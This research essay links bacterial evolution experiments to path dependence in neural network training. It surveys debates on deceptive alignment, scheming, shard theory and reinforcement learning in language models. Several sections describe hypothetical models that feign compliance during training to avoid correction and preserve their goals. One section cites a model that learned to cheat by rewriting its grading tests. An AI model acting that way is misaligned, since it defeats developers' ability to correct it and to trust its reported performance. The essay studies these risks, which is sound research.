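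Later genetic work identified much of the history behind the change. Some cells leaked acetate as they ate glucose, and others evolved to live on the acetate. One mutation that improved their use of acetate also made access to citrate slightly helpful instead of harmful. Then a rare duplication of DNA caused the citrate transporter to be switched on when oxygen was present. After that, natural selection could favour each improvement in citrate use, and the later steps no longer depended on such luck.

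Competition also mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even in the ancestor. But other cells were then adapting to glucose so quickly that they outcompeted the rare citrate users. Some of those adaptations later made citrate use harmful, until further mutations made it beneficial again.

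The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reports on a study in the *Journal of Bacteriology* that disputed that contingency explains the long delay. Other experiments have since produced citrate-using *E. coli*, but according to Blount, Lenski and Losos, this took prolonged and intense selection for that trait. Both findings could be right, since a trait may depend heavily on history under one selection regime and much less under another. The same could be true of a network behaviour that rarely appears under ordinary training but appears reliably when developers reward it directly.

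### From frozen samples to checkpoints

The bacterial experiment corresponds fairly closely to a forking experiment:

| Evolution of bacteria | Training of a network |
|---|---|
| Frozen sample | Checkpoint |
| Replay from a sample | Forked run |
| Mutation | Change in the weights |
| Growth on citrate | Learned behaviour, such as heading for the coin |
| Fitness on glucose | Loss on the training data |
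| Fitness on other sugars | Off-distribution behaviour |

Blount and his colleagues measured how the probability of one trait changed over a bacterial population's history. Most of the forking experiments on networks instead measured loss barriers or disagreement between copies. A researcher could follow the bacterial design more closely by forking a CoinRun agent at many checkpoints and counting how many copies from each checkpoint learn to head for the coin.

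Suppose the behaviour appears in 1% of copies from an early checkpoint and 10% of copies from a later one. With 50 copies from each, the early checkpoint would produce no examples about 60% of the time, and the later one about 0.5%. The researcher could then look for what changed between the two checkpoints, even if the loss was nearly the same.

Alignment researchers have also borrowed the concept of contingency itself. *Contingency*, a 2023 post from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, argues that people should ask what a trait is contingent on, rather than whether it is contingent or convergent. Its main example is trees, which evolved many times, but only among plants with specialised tissue for carrying water. That tissue evolved once, so trees are convergent among these plants but contingent on the tissue.

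The post applies this to situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. It suggests that this ability might depend on learning from data that the model's own actions have produced, in which case models trained in other ways would develop it less readily. The post presents this as a preliminary answer and doesn't test it.

One commenter objected that a trait that evolved only once might still evolve in every replay of evolution, because the first organisms to have it may have spread everywhere and left no room for rivals. The author agreed that a single origin is weak evidence without some knowledge of the chance events behind it. Lenski's experiment largely avoids this problem because bacteria in one flask can't take over another, and separate training runs avoid it too.

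### Where the comparison breaks down

Mutations arise at random, and natural selection acts on the cells that carry them. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once to lower the loss, so training has no direct counterpart to waiting 31,000 generations for the right mutations. Like natural selection, however, gradient descent does not favour a change that helps only after several more changes.

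A flask also contains hundreds of millions of cells, and several lineages can survive side by side. At least three coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use evolved. A training run has only one set of weights at a time. Different circuits may compete within the network, but no other network can take over from it. It isn't obvious whether this makes training more or less path-dependent than evolution, because following the slope of the loss removes much of the luck in finding an improvement, but there are no alternatives to fall back on.

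Changing environments are another source of contingency in nature. An asteroid helped end the age of the dinosaurs, and nothing like that happens to a network trained on a fixed dataset with a fixed loss. Lenski's flasks are a closer match because their temperature and food supply stay the same, but the bacteria still changed their surroundings by leaking acetate, which became food for other cells. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour affects which situations it learns from. When a network learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, its answers don't affect which pictures it sees next.

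The amount of convergence also depends on what counts as the same trait. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both extract grubs from wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and tongue while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. They have converged on a way of feeding but not on the anatomy for it. Likewise, networks that learn modular addition converge if the trait is giving the right answer, but not if it is using the clock algorithm. A researcher who chose the definition after seeing the results could use the same runs to support either view.

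McConwell and Currie distinguish accounts of contingency that depend on its source from those that ignore it in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*. An early event can change the probability of a later one in both bacteria and neural networks, but how often this happens depends on the source of the contingency, which in bacteria includes mutation rates and the way genes interact. Citrate use evolved in one of 12 bacterial populations, but we can't use that rate to estimate how many training runs out of 12 would produce a model with an unusual goal.

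## Arguments about deceptive alignment under each view

Researchers have tried to infer how likely deceptive alignment is from how training finds solutions, because nobody has trained enough large models to count how often it occurs, and a deceptive model would be hard to recognise. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger first assumed high path dependence and then low. His reasoning differed between the two cases, but in both he concluded that training would produce deceptive alignment by default.

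### Three models that all do well

Both arguments start from Hubinger's assumption that developers will eventually train models in environments so varied and difficult that no model can do well without fully understanding what the developers want. Developers would keep adding cases like the moved coin in CoinRun until no simple proxy worked. Hubinger used "training" to cover everything up to the first moment when a model could do catastrophic damage before anyone corrected it, so a model that keeps learning after release may still be in training.

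He considered three kinds of model that could pass such training. To illustrate them he borrowed an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible:

| Type of model | Its goal | Why it does well in training | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The developers' objective itself | It already has the right goal | Jesus, who has the same values as God |
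| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever the developers turn out to want | It works out what they want and does it | Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to learn what to do |
| Deceptively aligned | Something else, over the long term | Doing well now protects its chance to pursue that goal later | Blaise Pascal, who obeys to stay out of hell |

A corrigibly aligned model depends on a pointer, a rule for finding what the developers want. Hubinger compared this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. The rule usually picks out its mother, but it fails if a person hatched the egg. Learning more about ducks wouldn't help, because the duckling's goal was never "follow my mother".

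Hubinger didn't claim the list was complete. He expected real models to be a messy mixture of the three, but treated them as distinct types to make the analysis possible.

### The race between goals and knowledge

For the high path-dependence case, Hubinger picked the route to each type that seemed most plausible to him. He asked how many changes each route requires and how much each change improves performance, which are the two questions that matter most on that view.

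All three routes begin with a model that has picked up a collection of proxies, such as "go right". Training then improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world. At some point that knowledge includes the training process and what the developers are trying to teach. The outcome depends on how good the proxies are by then.

If the model's proxies are already perfect, the model is internally aligned and stays that way, because becoming deceptive wouldn't improve its performance. Hubinger thought this order of events very unlikely. Improving a proxy and improving knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve both at once instead of finishing one first. He also thought that most early gains come from knowledge. As evidence, he noted that developers use far more computation to pretrain a language model, which mostly teaches it about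 the world, than to fine-tune it to do what they want. A listener objected that this could equally mean that the goal takes little computation to learn. Hubinger conceded that the comparison doesn't show when a model would understand its training well enough to be deceptive.

Suppose the model's knowledge becomes a better guide to the right action than its proxies are. For illustration, the proxies might lead to the right action in 80% of training situations, while the model knows enough to work out the right action in 95%. Any change that makes the model act on its knowledge could then gain up to 15 percentage points.

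One such change replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But many pointers are only nearly right. For example, the model might aim at what a certain computer has recorded, what the person giving instructions says, or what the head of the company says. Each of these differs from the real objective in some situations, and training would have to correct the errors one by one. Hubinger considered this route easier than the first but still long.

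The other change extends the agent's proxy goal from getting coins only in the current episode (one round of the game) to getting them in all future episodes as well. If the agent understands its training and can plan, it can work out that behaving as the developers want will keep them from changing or replacing it, so that it can collect coins later. This gives it a reason to use everything it knows about the developers' wishes, even though its goal doesn't specify them, and it gains all 15 points at once. Hubinger therefore thought this was the shortest route with the largest reward.

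Afterwards the goal would stop changing. A model that complies to get future coins and one that complies to get future stamps give the same outputs in training, so their loss is the same and its gradient does not turn one goal into the other. The same happened in the linear model with two weights, which kept what it had learned from a discarded example because the new data produced no gradient that would change it. Hubinger's one exception was regularisation such as weight decay, which acts on the weights even when the loss is flat.

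This account implies high path dependence only in which early proxy becomes fixed. If the last route is so much easier, nearly every run should end in deception, and a developer could predict that without following any particular run. But one model might pursue coins and another something else, and nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour in training.

### The same reasoning with the opposite result

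David Wheaton also reasoned from the order in which a model acquires its properties, but he put the chance of deceptive alignment by default below 1% for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. He assumed that developers would pretrain such a model on text, then use human feedback on many kinds of task to fine-tune it to follow directions within ethical limits.

In his analysis, a deceptive model needs four things: goals about the outside world, goals that reach beyond the current episode, an understanding of the intended goal, and awareness that it is a model in training. If the model comes to understand the intended goal before it has goals of its own, there is no reason for training to build a separate proxy, since the better target is already available. If it comes to understand the intended goal after forming its first goals but before forming long-term ones,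 its proxy lowers its performance for a time and it has no motive to hide this. Training can correct the proxy during that period.

Wheaton thought that one of these safe orders was far more likely. A pretrained model already has concepts such as following directions and acting ethically, so fine-tuning only has to connect its behaviour to them. Even a mistaken concept would be enough at first. A model that aims to follow ethical rules but misunderstands some of them can't pretend to follow the right rules while pursuing the wrong ones, because it doesn't know that they differ. When its mistake leads to a bad answer, the correction improves both its understanding and its goal. The same isn't true of a model whose goal is to make paperclips, because its goal and its understanding of the rules are separate from the start.

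He also disputed the claim that lengthening a goal takes only a small change. Suppose that close oversight will last for another 10,000 episodes and that the model's goal covers only the current one. Extending the goal to two episodes gives the model no reason to pretend to be aligned, since it couldn't act freely in either. It might even lower performance, if the model gives up some reward in this episode for more in the next. The benefit appears only when the goal reaches past the 10,000th episode. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights, which at this point leads back towards short-term goals.

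Long-term goals and awareness of training raise a similar difficulty. Let h stand for how far the goal reaches and s for the model's awareness of its situation, and suppose that the benefit of deception is roughly their product:

benefit = s · h

The slope with respect to h is s, and the slope with respect to s is h. If both start at zero, both slopes are zero, so neither property can develop through its contribution to deception. In Hubinger's account, awareness develops for other reasons. A model that carries out tasks in the world plans better if it knows what it is, and one that answers questions about machine learning might do better by examining itself. Wheaton replied that predicting internet text gives little reason to develop such awareness. This argument applies more to pretraining than to later stages, and Hubinger himself guessed that pretraining alone wouldn't make language models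 deceptive, because "predict the text" is a simple objective to learn.

The argument about slopes works well against goals that lengthen gradually under pressure towards deception, but it's weaker against goals that are long-term for some other reason. A goal such as "more coins" may never have had a time limit, so it wouldn't need to lengthen. Developers may also reward models for work that takes a long time to produce results. Wheaton expected them to do this, but only after training on shorter tasks had already given the model the intended goal.

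Robert Kirk raised related doubts in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He argued that a model can't have long-term goals until it can represent and plan for the long term, and that some proxy goals apply only at particular times. For example, "start wrapping up the task" is useful only near the end of an episode, and it isn't clear what extending it indefinitely would mean. Kirk also questioned whether a model's knowledge would get so far ahead of its goals. He argued that a model probably learns to represent the developers' objective because doing so improves its actions, in which case the representation would influence behaviour while it is still forming and the 15-point gap would not appear.

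Much of this dispute is about how hard it is to aim a model at a concept it already has. Hubinger thinks this takes a long series of corrections, because many nearby concepts are slightly wrong. Wheaton considers it the easy part, since the model has already learned the concept in pretraining. His picture seems closer to how developers build language models, which learn a lot about what people want before they are trained to act. But a model can have a concept without acting on it. Wheaton also limited his argument to fields with plenty of pretraining data, and allowed that robots might be different.

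### Counting bits instead of steps

For the low path-dependence case, Hubinger ignored the order of events and compared the finished models. He asked which of them training would be most likely to produce, using the two inductive biases he felt best able to analyse. One is simplicity, measured by how much code it would take to write the algorithm stored in the weights. The other is speed, measured by how much computation the algorithm needs to reach an answer.

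He divided each model into three parts:

length of model = length of world knowledge + length of planning method + length of goal

All three types need to know the same things about the world and to plan equally well, so he took those two parts to be equal and compared the goals. An internally aligned model has to specify the whole objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs the shortest pointer that always leads to that objective. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, so it can have the shortest one.

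In the standard mathematical version of a simplicity bias, each extra bit of length makes a solution half as likely. Suppose the internally aligned model encodes the full objective in 1,000 bits, the corrigible model encodes a pointer to it in 300, and the deceptive model encodes the simplest long-term goal in 50. The deceptive model is then 2²⁵⁰ times as likely as the corrigible one. If the objective took only 40 bits, the internally aligned model would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the deceptive one. Hubinger's conclusion therefore depends on the objective being complicated. As the objective gets more complicated, its encoding and the pointer get longer, while the simplest long-term goal stays the same length.

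This also let him express how difficult the problem might be. A fairly simple change to training might close a gap of 10 bits, while a gap of 10,000 bits might require developers to redesign the whole process. He didn't know which was closer to the truth, but said he would be surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in either direction.

Kirk mainly objected to the calculation. A deceptive model can do well in training only if its world knowledge already contains a description of the developers' objective. If all three types of model have the same world knowledge, the aligned ones contain that description too, and their goals only have to refer to it. The 1,000 bits in the example would then be part of the world knowledge that all three share. If a reference took 20 bits, an aligned model would be 30 bits shorter than a deceptive one.

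Hubinger had partly anticipated this. He said in the talk that a deceptive model can work out what the developers want while running, so the weights don't need to store it. But an aligned model can do the same. The remaining argument is that a deceptive model's own interests direct it to whatever training rewards, while an aligned model's reference has to single out the right thing among many similar ones. That might take more than 20 bits, but there's no obvious reason it should take as many as storing the full objective.

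Favouring faster models would work against deception, because an internally aligned model can act on its goal directly, whereas a deceptive one also has to work out that compliance serves its goal and what compliance requires. Hubinger thought this gave aligned models an advantage but expected it to matter little, because developers build larger models so that they can do more computation. He also cited translation experiments in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new text, which suggested to him that favouring speed leads to poor generalisation. However, the number of weights is only a rough proxy for the number of reasoning steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much a few extra steps would disadvantage a deceptive model.

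### What a counting argument counts

Before comparing lengths, Hubinger gave a quicker version of the argument. There is essentially one Jesus, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

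*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies to the counting argument with a parody. Far more possible networks memorise their training data than generalise from it, because a network that only memorises can give any answers to new inputs. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that memorise, but in practice it often produces networks that generalise.

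They worked this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all the assignments that fit the 992 examples are wrong about most of the other pairs, yet the network learned to add. Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope described experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail elsewhere. These networks scored under 53% on a two-way choice, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training, and their weights were often close to those of the ordinary network.

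They argue that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there's no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if one counts the angles at which a die could come to rest instead of its six faces, the principle predicts that the die will often balance on a corner.

Hubinger answered that his argument had never counted functions in this way, and that a proper count gives the right result for the parody too. Suppose a 1,000-bit memory must hold a program that matches some points on a straight line. If a program for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can hold anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the memory produce the line. A table of the individual points might take 600 bits, which leaves 2⁴⁰⁰ settings, fewer by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. Shorter programs are more numerous under this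 count, so it predicts generalisation. It also favours deceptive models if their goals really are shorter.

This reply defends the method against the parody, but one reader of the essay asked what counting adds once each possibility is weighted by its simplicity. It seems to add very little, since having more Pascals than Luthers matters only if a Pascal takes fewer bits to specify, and Kirk disputed that it does. One of the essay's authors also saw no reason why results about programs on an idealised computer should apply to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that he had no proof that they do, and said that many of his assumptions could be wrong.

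Kirk accepted for the sake of argument that a model has a distinct goal, but Belrose and Pope didn't. They argued that training shapes a network as a whole, and that a general-purpose planner that could be given any goal would be wasteful because it couldn't take advantage of the particular task. On their view, a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and "its goal" is a summary of them that people supply afterwards. Even a built-in scoring rule need not be a goal in the worrying sense. They imagined a hospital system that generates possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched harder, it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than blackmail the hospital.

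If they are right, both of Hubinger's arguments face a serious problem, since one extends a proxy in time while leaving everything else in place and the other counts the goal separately from the planner. But the planner in the example only ranks the options it receives. Developers who reward a model for achieving results in unfamiliar situations are training it to plan for itself, and a collection of habits may not be enough for that.

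Belrose and Pope also claimed that the known inductive biases of neural networks count against deception. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a deceptive model must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. This is relevant evidence, but any capable model has to respond sharply to small cues, since adding the word "not" to an instruction should change the whole response. They finally estimated the probability of deception arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is a lot of confidence to draw from the failure of some arguments for it.

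### Carlsmith's weaker argument

The counting argument that Belrose and Pope quoted comes from Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which considers the path training takes separately from the final model's properties. In the strict version, more goals are compatible with scheming than with not scheming, so other things being equal we should expect a schemer. Carlsmith preferred what he called the hazy version, though he admitted it was "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

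The hazy counting argument doesn't require a view on path dependence, since the "ways" it counts can be routes through training, finished models or both. That makes it harder to refute, but also harder to get a number from. Belrose and Pope pointed out that someone could once have made the same argument about memorisation, and would have been wrong. Carlsmith replied that they had offered nothing to replace indifference where it seems reasonable. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there is no other evidence, most of us would give each resident a probability of about one in a thousand. This reasoning supports treating deception as a possibility, but it doesn't show how probable deception is, because nobody has a list of "ways" comparable to the list of residents.

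Carlsmith also criticized the usual simplicity argument as vague about what simplicity means and in what sense gradient descent selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a program that would do what the network does, but gradient descent doesn't produce that program, and a short program might need an awkward arrangement of weights. Carlsmith did not dismiss the risk, though. His probability of scheming applied to goal-directed models trained on varied, long tasks, but he agreed that some of the arguments could in principle apply to models that only predict text.

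### Why the two arguments agree

Hubinger's two arguments are not fully independent, because they share several assumptions. Both assume that the model understands exactly what the developers want, that the objective is complicated, and that the goal is separate from the rest of the model. Both also rely on the claim that it's easier to give a model some long-term goal than the right goal, where "easier" means fewer steps under high path dependence and fewer bits under low path dependence. An objection to this claim therefore weakens both arguments. If the model already represents the objective, as Kirk argued, adding a reference to it could take few steps as well as few bits.

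The choice between the two views affected Hubinger's reasoning more than his conclusion. He considered the low path-dependence analysis more robust because simplicity and speed are better understood and it doesn't require tracking a sequence of events. The choice also affects which remedies are suitable, since inspecting a model early makes most sense if the proxies it learns early persist.

His estimates depended much more on the kind of training. In a comment under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he put the chance of deceptively aligned models at about 80% if transformative AI first came from reinforcement learning in complex environments, and at about 30% if it first came from language modelling. He asked readers not to take the figures too seriously. In the same discussion, he gave a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by deceptive alignment, which Paul Christiano, another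 alignment researcher, called "quite implausible".

### Testing the order of events

The path arguments lead to predictions about what happens during training, so experiments could in principle decide between them. Finding a finished model that feigns compliance wouldn't be enough. The model might have understood the intended goal late, as in Hubinger's account, understood it early without adopting it, or picked up the behaviour from text about deceptive AI systems. If the experimenters had supplied the conflicting goal themselves, through instructions or special training, the result would show what a model does with such a goal but not whether ordinary training would produce one.

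A better test would use checkpoints from several runs with different seeds. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure how well the model can describe the intended goal, whether it can tell that it is in training, how far ahead it plans, and whether it behaves differently when it seems unobserved. Hubinger's account predicts that the model will know more about the intended goal than its behaviour reflects, until it develops longer-term goals and its behaviour suddenly matches what it knows. On Wheaton's account, the model's behaviour should match its best understanding of the goal throughout training, including any mistakes in that understanding.

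A deceptive model's good behaviour doesn't show that its goal is the intended one, so the most important measurement is also the least reliable. A sudden improvement could mean that training had found the right pointer to the intended goal or that the model had started to pretend. Earlier checkpoints would be easier to interpret, because a model that doesn't yet understand its training has no reason to hide anything.

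## Shard theory and other accounts based on reinforcement history

Hubinger's path argument begins with a model that has already learned a collection of proxies. Shard theory is an attempt to explain where such proxies come from and why some might last. Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed it in 2022 as a theory of human values, and Turner later applied it to AI systems. On this account, an agent's values depend on its reinforcement history, meaning which rewards it received, in what order, and what it was doing when it received them.

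### Reward as reinforcement

People often talk about reward as the thing a reinforcement learning agent wants. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this is usually a mistake, at least for agents trained with policy gradients. In these methods, a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. When an action earns reward R, the simplest version changes the weights as follows:

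θ → θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

This step makes the same action more likely in that situation and in similar ones, and R sets the size of the step. This works even if the agent has no representation of reward.

Turner imagined a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's tendency to notice trash, pick it up and throw it away. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press the button, because its past rewards followed decisions about trash. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

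The outcome could be different if the robot hit the button by accident early in training, because the reward would make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner proposed keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the right-hand wall accompanied reward on every training level.

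Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but later withdrew this as a general claim. A gradient step changes any weights whose adjustment would make the action more probable, which can include weights that had little influence on the original decision. His revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

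### From a reflex to a plan

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in contexts like those where it was reinforced. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre CHAI, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

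Pope and Turner's own essay follows a baby that learns to seek juice:

1. The baby drinks some juice, and the taste triggers reward. It learns to grab and drink any juice it sees in front of it.
2. Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, and begins to keep track of objects it can't see.
3. One day the juice is behind the baby. It happens to turn around, sees the juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens turning around as well as grabbing, in situations where the baby knows there is juice behind it.
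4. After many such events, the baby learns a crude form of planning, in which it makes whatever movement it predicts will bring juice into view.
5. Other shards have formed in the same way, perhaps including one for being near friendly adults. When the shards favour different plans, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely, which Pope and Turner compare to bidding.

The third step shows how early learning can shape later values. Turning around led to reward only because the baby already had the habit of grabbing juice. Without that habit, it would have seen the juice and done nothing, and there would have been no reward to reinforce turning around.

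### What has to last

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) applies the theory to a robot that its developers want to value diamonds. Turner said that he was making up the details and that many of them would turn out to be wrong. In his story, the robot starts with a pretrained concept of a diamond. The developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and other objects. After that, every task ends near a diamond, whether it is a maze or a game of chess. The diamond shard therefore grows in every task, unlike a shard for solving mazes, which grows only in mazes.

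This plan needs the early influence to persist, to steer the robot towards experiences that strengthen that influence, and to resist replacement. Turner gave two reasons to expect resistance. Once the robot gets its reward by acting on the diamond concept, training provides little signal to develop a rival concept, much as in Cotra's explanation of the thneeb network. Later, a robot that understands its own training would try to avoid updates that made it care less about diamonds. Hubinger's deceptive model has the same motive to protect its goal, but in Turner's story the goal is the one the developers intended.

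Shard theory requires high consistency over time, but different seeds could produce either similar or different values. A developer using Turner's plan would want similar values across runs, so that every run produced a robot that values diamonds. Turner cited evidence that networks with different designs learn examples in a similar order, as a reason to expect experiments on smaller systems to be informative.

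*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* leaves open the possibility that the two kinds of consistency do not trade off, and shard theory might be a case where they don't. The theory could still be right if a hundred runs all ended with the same values. Evidence that later training routinely dissolves early shards would count against it much more.

### When the agent chooses its own data

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what it learns from, so a slight early preference can give it more experience of one kind, which can strengthen the preference.

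One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected this feedback loop to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. The commenter noted that it arises by default in reinforcement learning and in active learning, where a model influences which examples it learns from. It doesn't arise in ordinary pretraining, where a language model predicts text that people have already written. The degree of path dependence in future systems would therefore depend on how developers build them. A reply added that language models could acquire a similar loop through techniques that use their own written reasoning.

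A slot machine with two levers shows how the loop can lock in an agent's behaviour. Lever A pays 1 on 30% of pulls, and lever B pays 1 on 60%. The agent keeps an average of what each lever has paid, starting from zero, and always pulls the lever with the higher average. If the averages are equal, it chooses at random.

Suppose the agent pulls A first and wins. A's average is now 1, while B's is still 0. Further pulls will bring A's average down towards 0.3, but never back to 0, so this first win keeps the agent from ever trying B.

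The agent settles on A in a third of runs. Both averages stay at zero until the first win, so the agent keeps choosing at random. On each of these pulls, the probability of winning with A is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the probability of winning with B is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The first win is therefore half as likely to come from A as from B, and it is enough to predict all the agent's later choices. Agents that settle on A earn 0.3 per pull on average, and the others earn 0.6.

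Forced exploration, such as making the agent choose at random on 10% of its pulls, removes this effect. An agent stuck on A now tries B about once every 20 pulls, and its average reward for B soon rises above its average for A. In the long run, every agent pulls B about 95% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.585 per pull, regardless of which lever rewarded it first.

Policy-gradient training is less rigid, because it rarely reduces an action's probability to exactly zero. Let p be the probability of pulling B, controlled by a single weight w through p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The expected reward then rises with w at the rate

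0.3 · p(1 − p)

where 0.3 is the difference between the levers' average payments. This rate is 0.075 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.003 when p is 0.01. An agent that already strongly favours A therefore gets a much weaker push towards B. If p is 0.0001, a run of 1,000 pulls has only about a 10% chance of including B even once.

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best policy, but only if the agent explores enough. Turner argued that agents in the real world can't meet this condition, since an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Developers can force more exploration in a simulator, but some history dependence is likely to remain wherever mistakes do serious damage.

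### The mouse and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, 2023) is the most detailed study of the inside of an agent of this kind. The team examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

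The team studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. A simple statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes divided. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team controlled for the number of steps to it. This suggests that visual closeness made the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese, since only the number of steps should have mattered if the mouse were just seeking the shortest route to it.

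Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels (grids of internal activity) that tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 activity values to a high number could often send the mouse to a chosen location. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

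These findings fit shard theory's view that a network can have several goals that become active in different contexts. They don't test its claims about training history, because the team studied a finished network. The attraction to the corner could have formed before the attraction to cheese, after it or at the same time. The results were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions. This is compatible with shard theory but isn't evidence that early influences persist.

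### Reinforcement learning in language models

Developers now often apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, having a model attempt a task many times and rewarding successful attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a pattern, found in several studies, in which this training concentrates probability on some of the reasoning behaviours the model already had, and its outputs become less varied. Some models even produced "aha moments", in which they appear to notice and correct their own mistakes, before reinforcement learning.

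*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a more controlled test of the feedback loop. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games played by an ideal Bayesian player, then used reinforcement learning to reward success. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched after a failure about as often as the player would have. Reinforcement learning generally moved them towards the best policy, increasing switching where it helped and reducing it elsewhere. But when the researchers made switching rare in the initial training games, reinforcement learning made it even rarer. As with the second lever, the models rarely tried switching, so they had little chance to learn that it worked.

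Supplying examples of the missing behaviour can help. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on tasks that required combining simple operations. Some models could carry out every operation reliably but didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. After a modest amount of training on worked combinations, they could produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. The worked combinations served much the same purpose as forcing the slot-machine agent to try B.

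Models that behave similarly at one stage can respond differently to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed in the last part of their pretraining but, after fine-tuning, matched in capability, instruction following and how often they refused requests. Identical further training, including reinforcement learning, had different effects on their refusals, so their earlier training had left a difference that the usual tests didn't detect.

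In these studies, the relevant history comes mainly from text or worked examples rather than early rewards. A closer test of shard theory would reward behaviour X for a while, then reward X and Y equally, and compare the result with a run in which Y came first. X and Y would have to be equally likely at the start, which researchers could arrange with the method in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which uses fine-tuning to control how often a model produces a chosen output before reinforcement learning begins. If the two runs still favoured different behaviours after long training with forced exploration, the difference would be hard to explain by a lack of experience with either behaviour.

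### Objections

The most serious objection is that later training might replace early shards with something more general that earns more reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a language model that first tried and failed to cheat by rewriting the tests used to grade it, went back to solving problems properly, and later learned to cheat successfully despite having been rewarded for honest solutions.

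One commenter on the diamond story doubted that early shards would persist in very large networks. Each update to such a network is small, so training stays closer to the linear case, in which order matters less. The commenter also saw no reason why a gradient step would favour a successful shard over everything else in the network that could have contributed to the same action. Large networks might instead behave like approximate Bayesian learners that maintain many hypotheses at once. The commenter thought it "too good to be true" that real training would depart from ideal Bayesian learning in exactly the ways alignment needs.

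Turner answered that what reinforcement learning finds depends on what the agent explores, so it doesn't simply search for policies with ever higher reward. That answers the objection only for behaviours the agent never tries. If the agent sometimes stumbles on a better strategy, later training can strengthen it, as in the slot-machine example. The commenter also conceded that developers usually train larger networks on more data, so the total amount of path dependence might not fall.

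Other critics questioned whether the robot would learn to value diamonds at all. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) predicts a jumble of related goals, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, and being near diamonds. Turner replied that these might form alongside the intended goal rather than instead of it, but agreed that a main way his story could fail was that the right shard might not form. He also accepted another reader's complaint that shard theory has a substantial gap between simple reflexes and the later stage where shards negotiate over plans. Because of this gap, the theory can't be used to predict much about which early influences survive the process.

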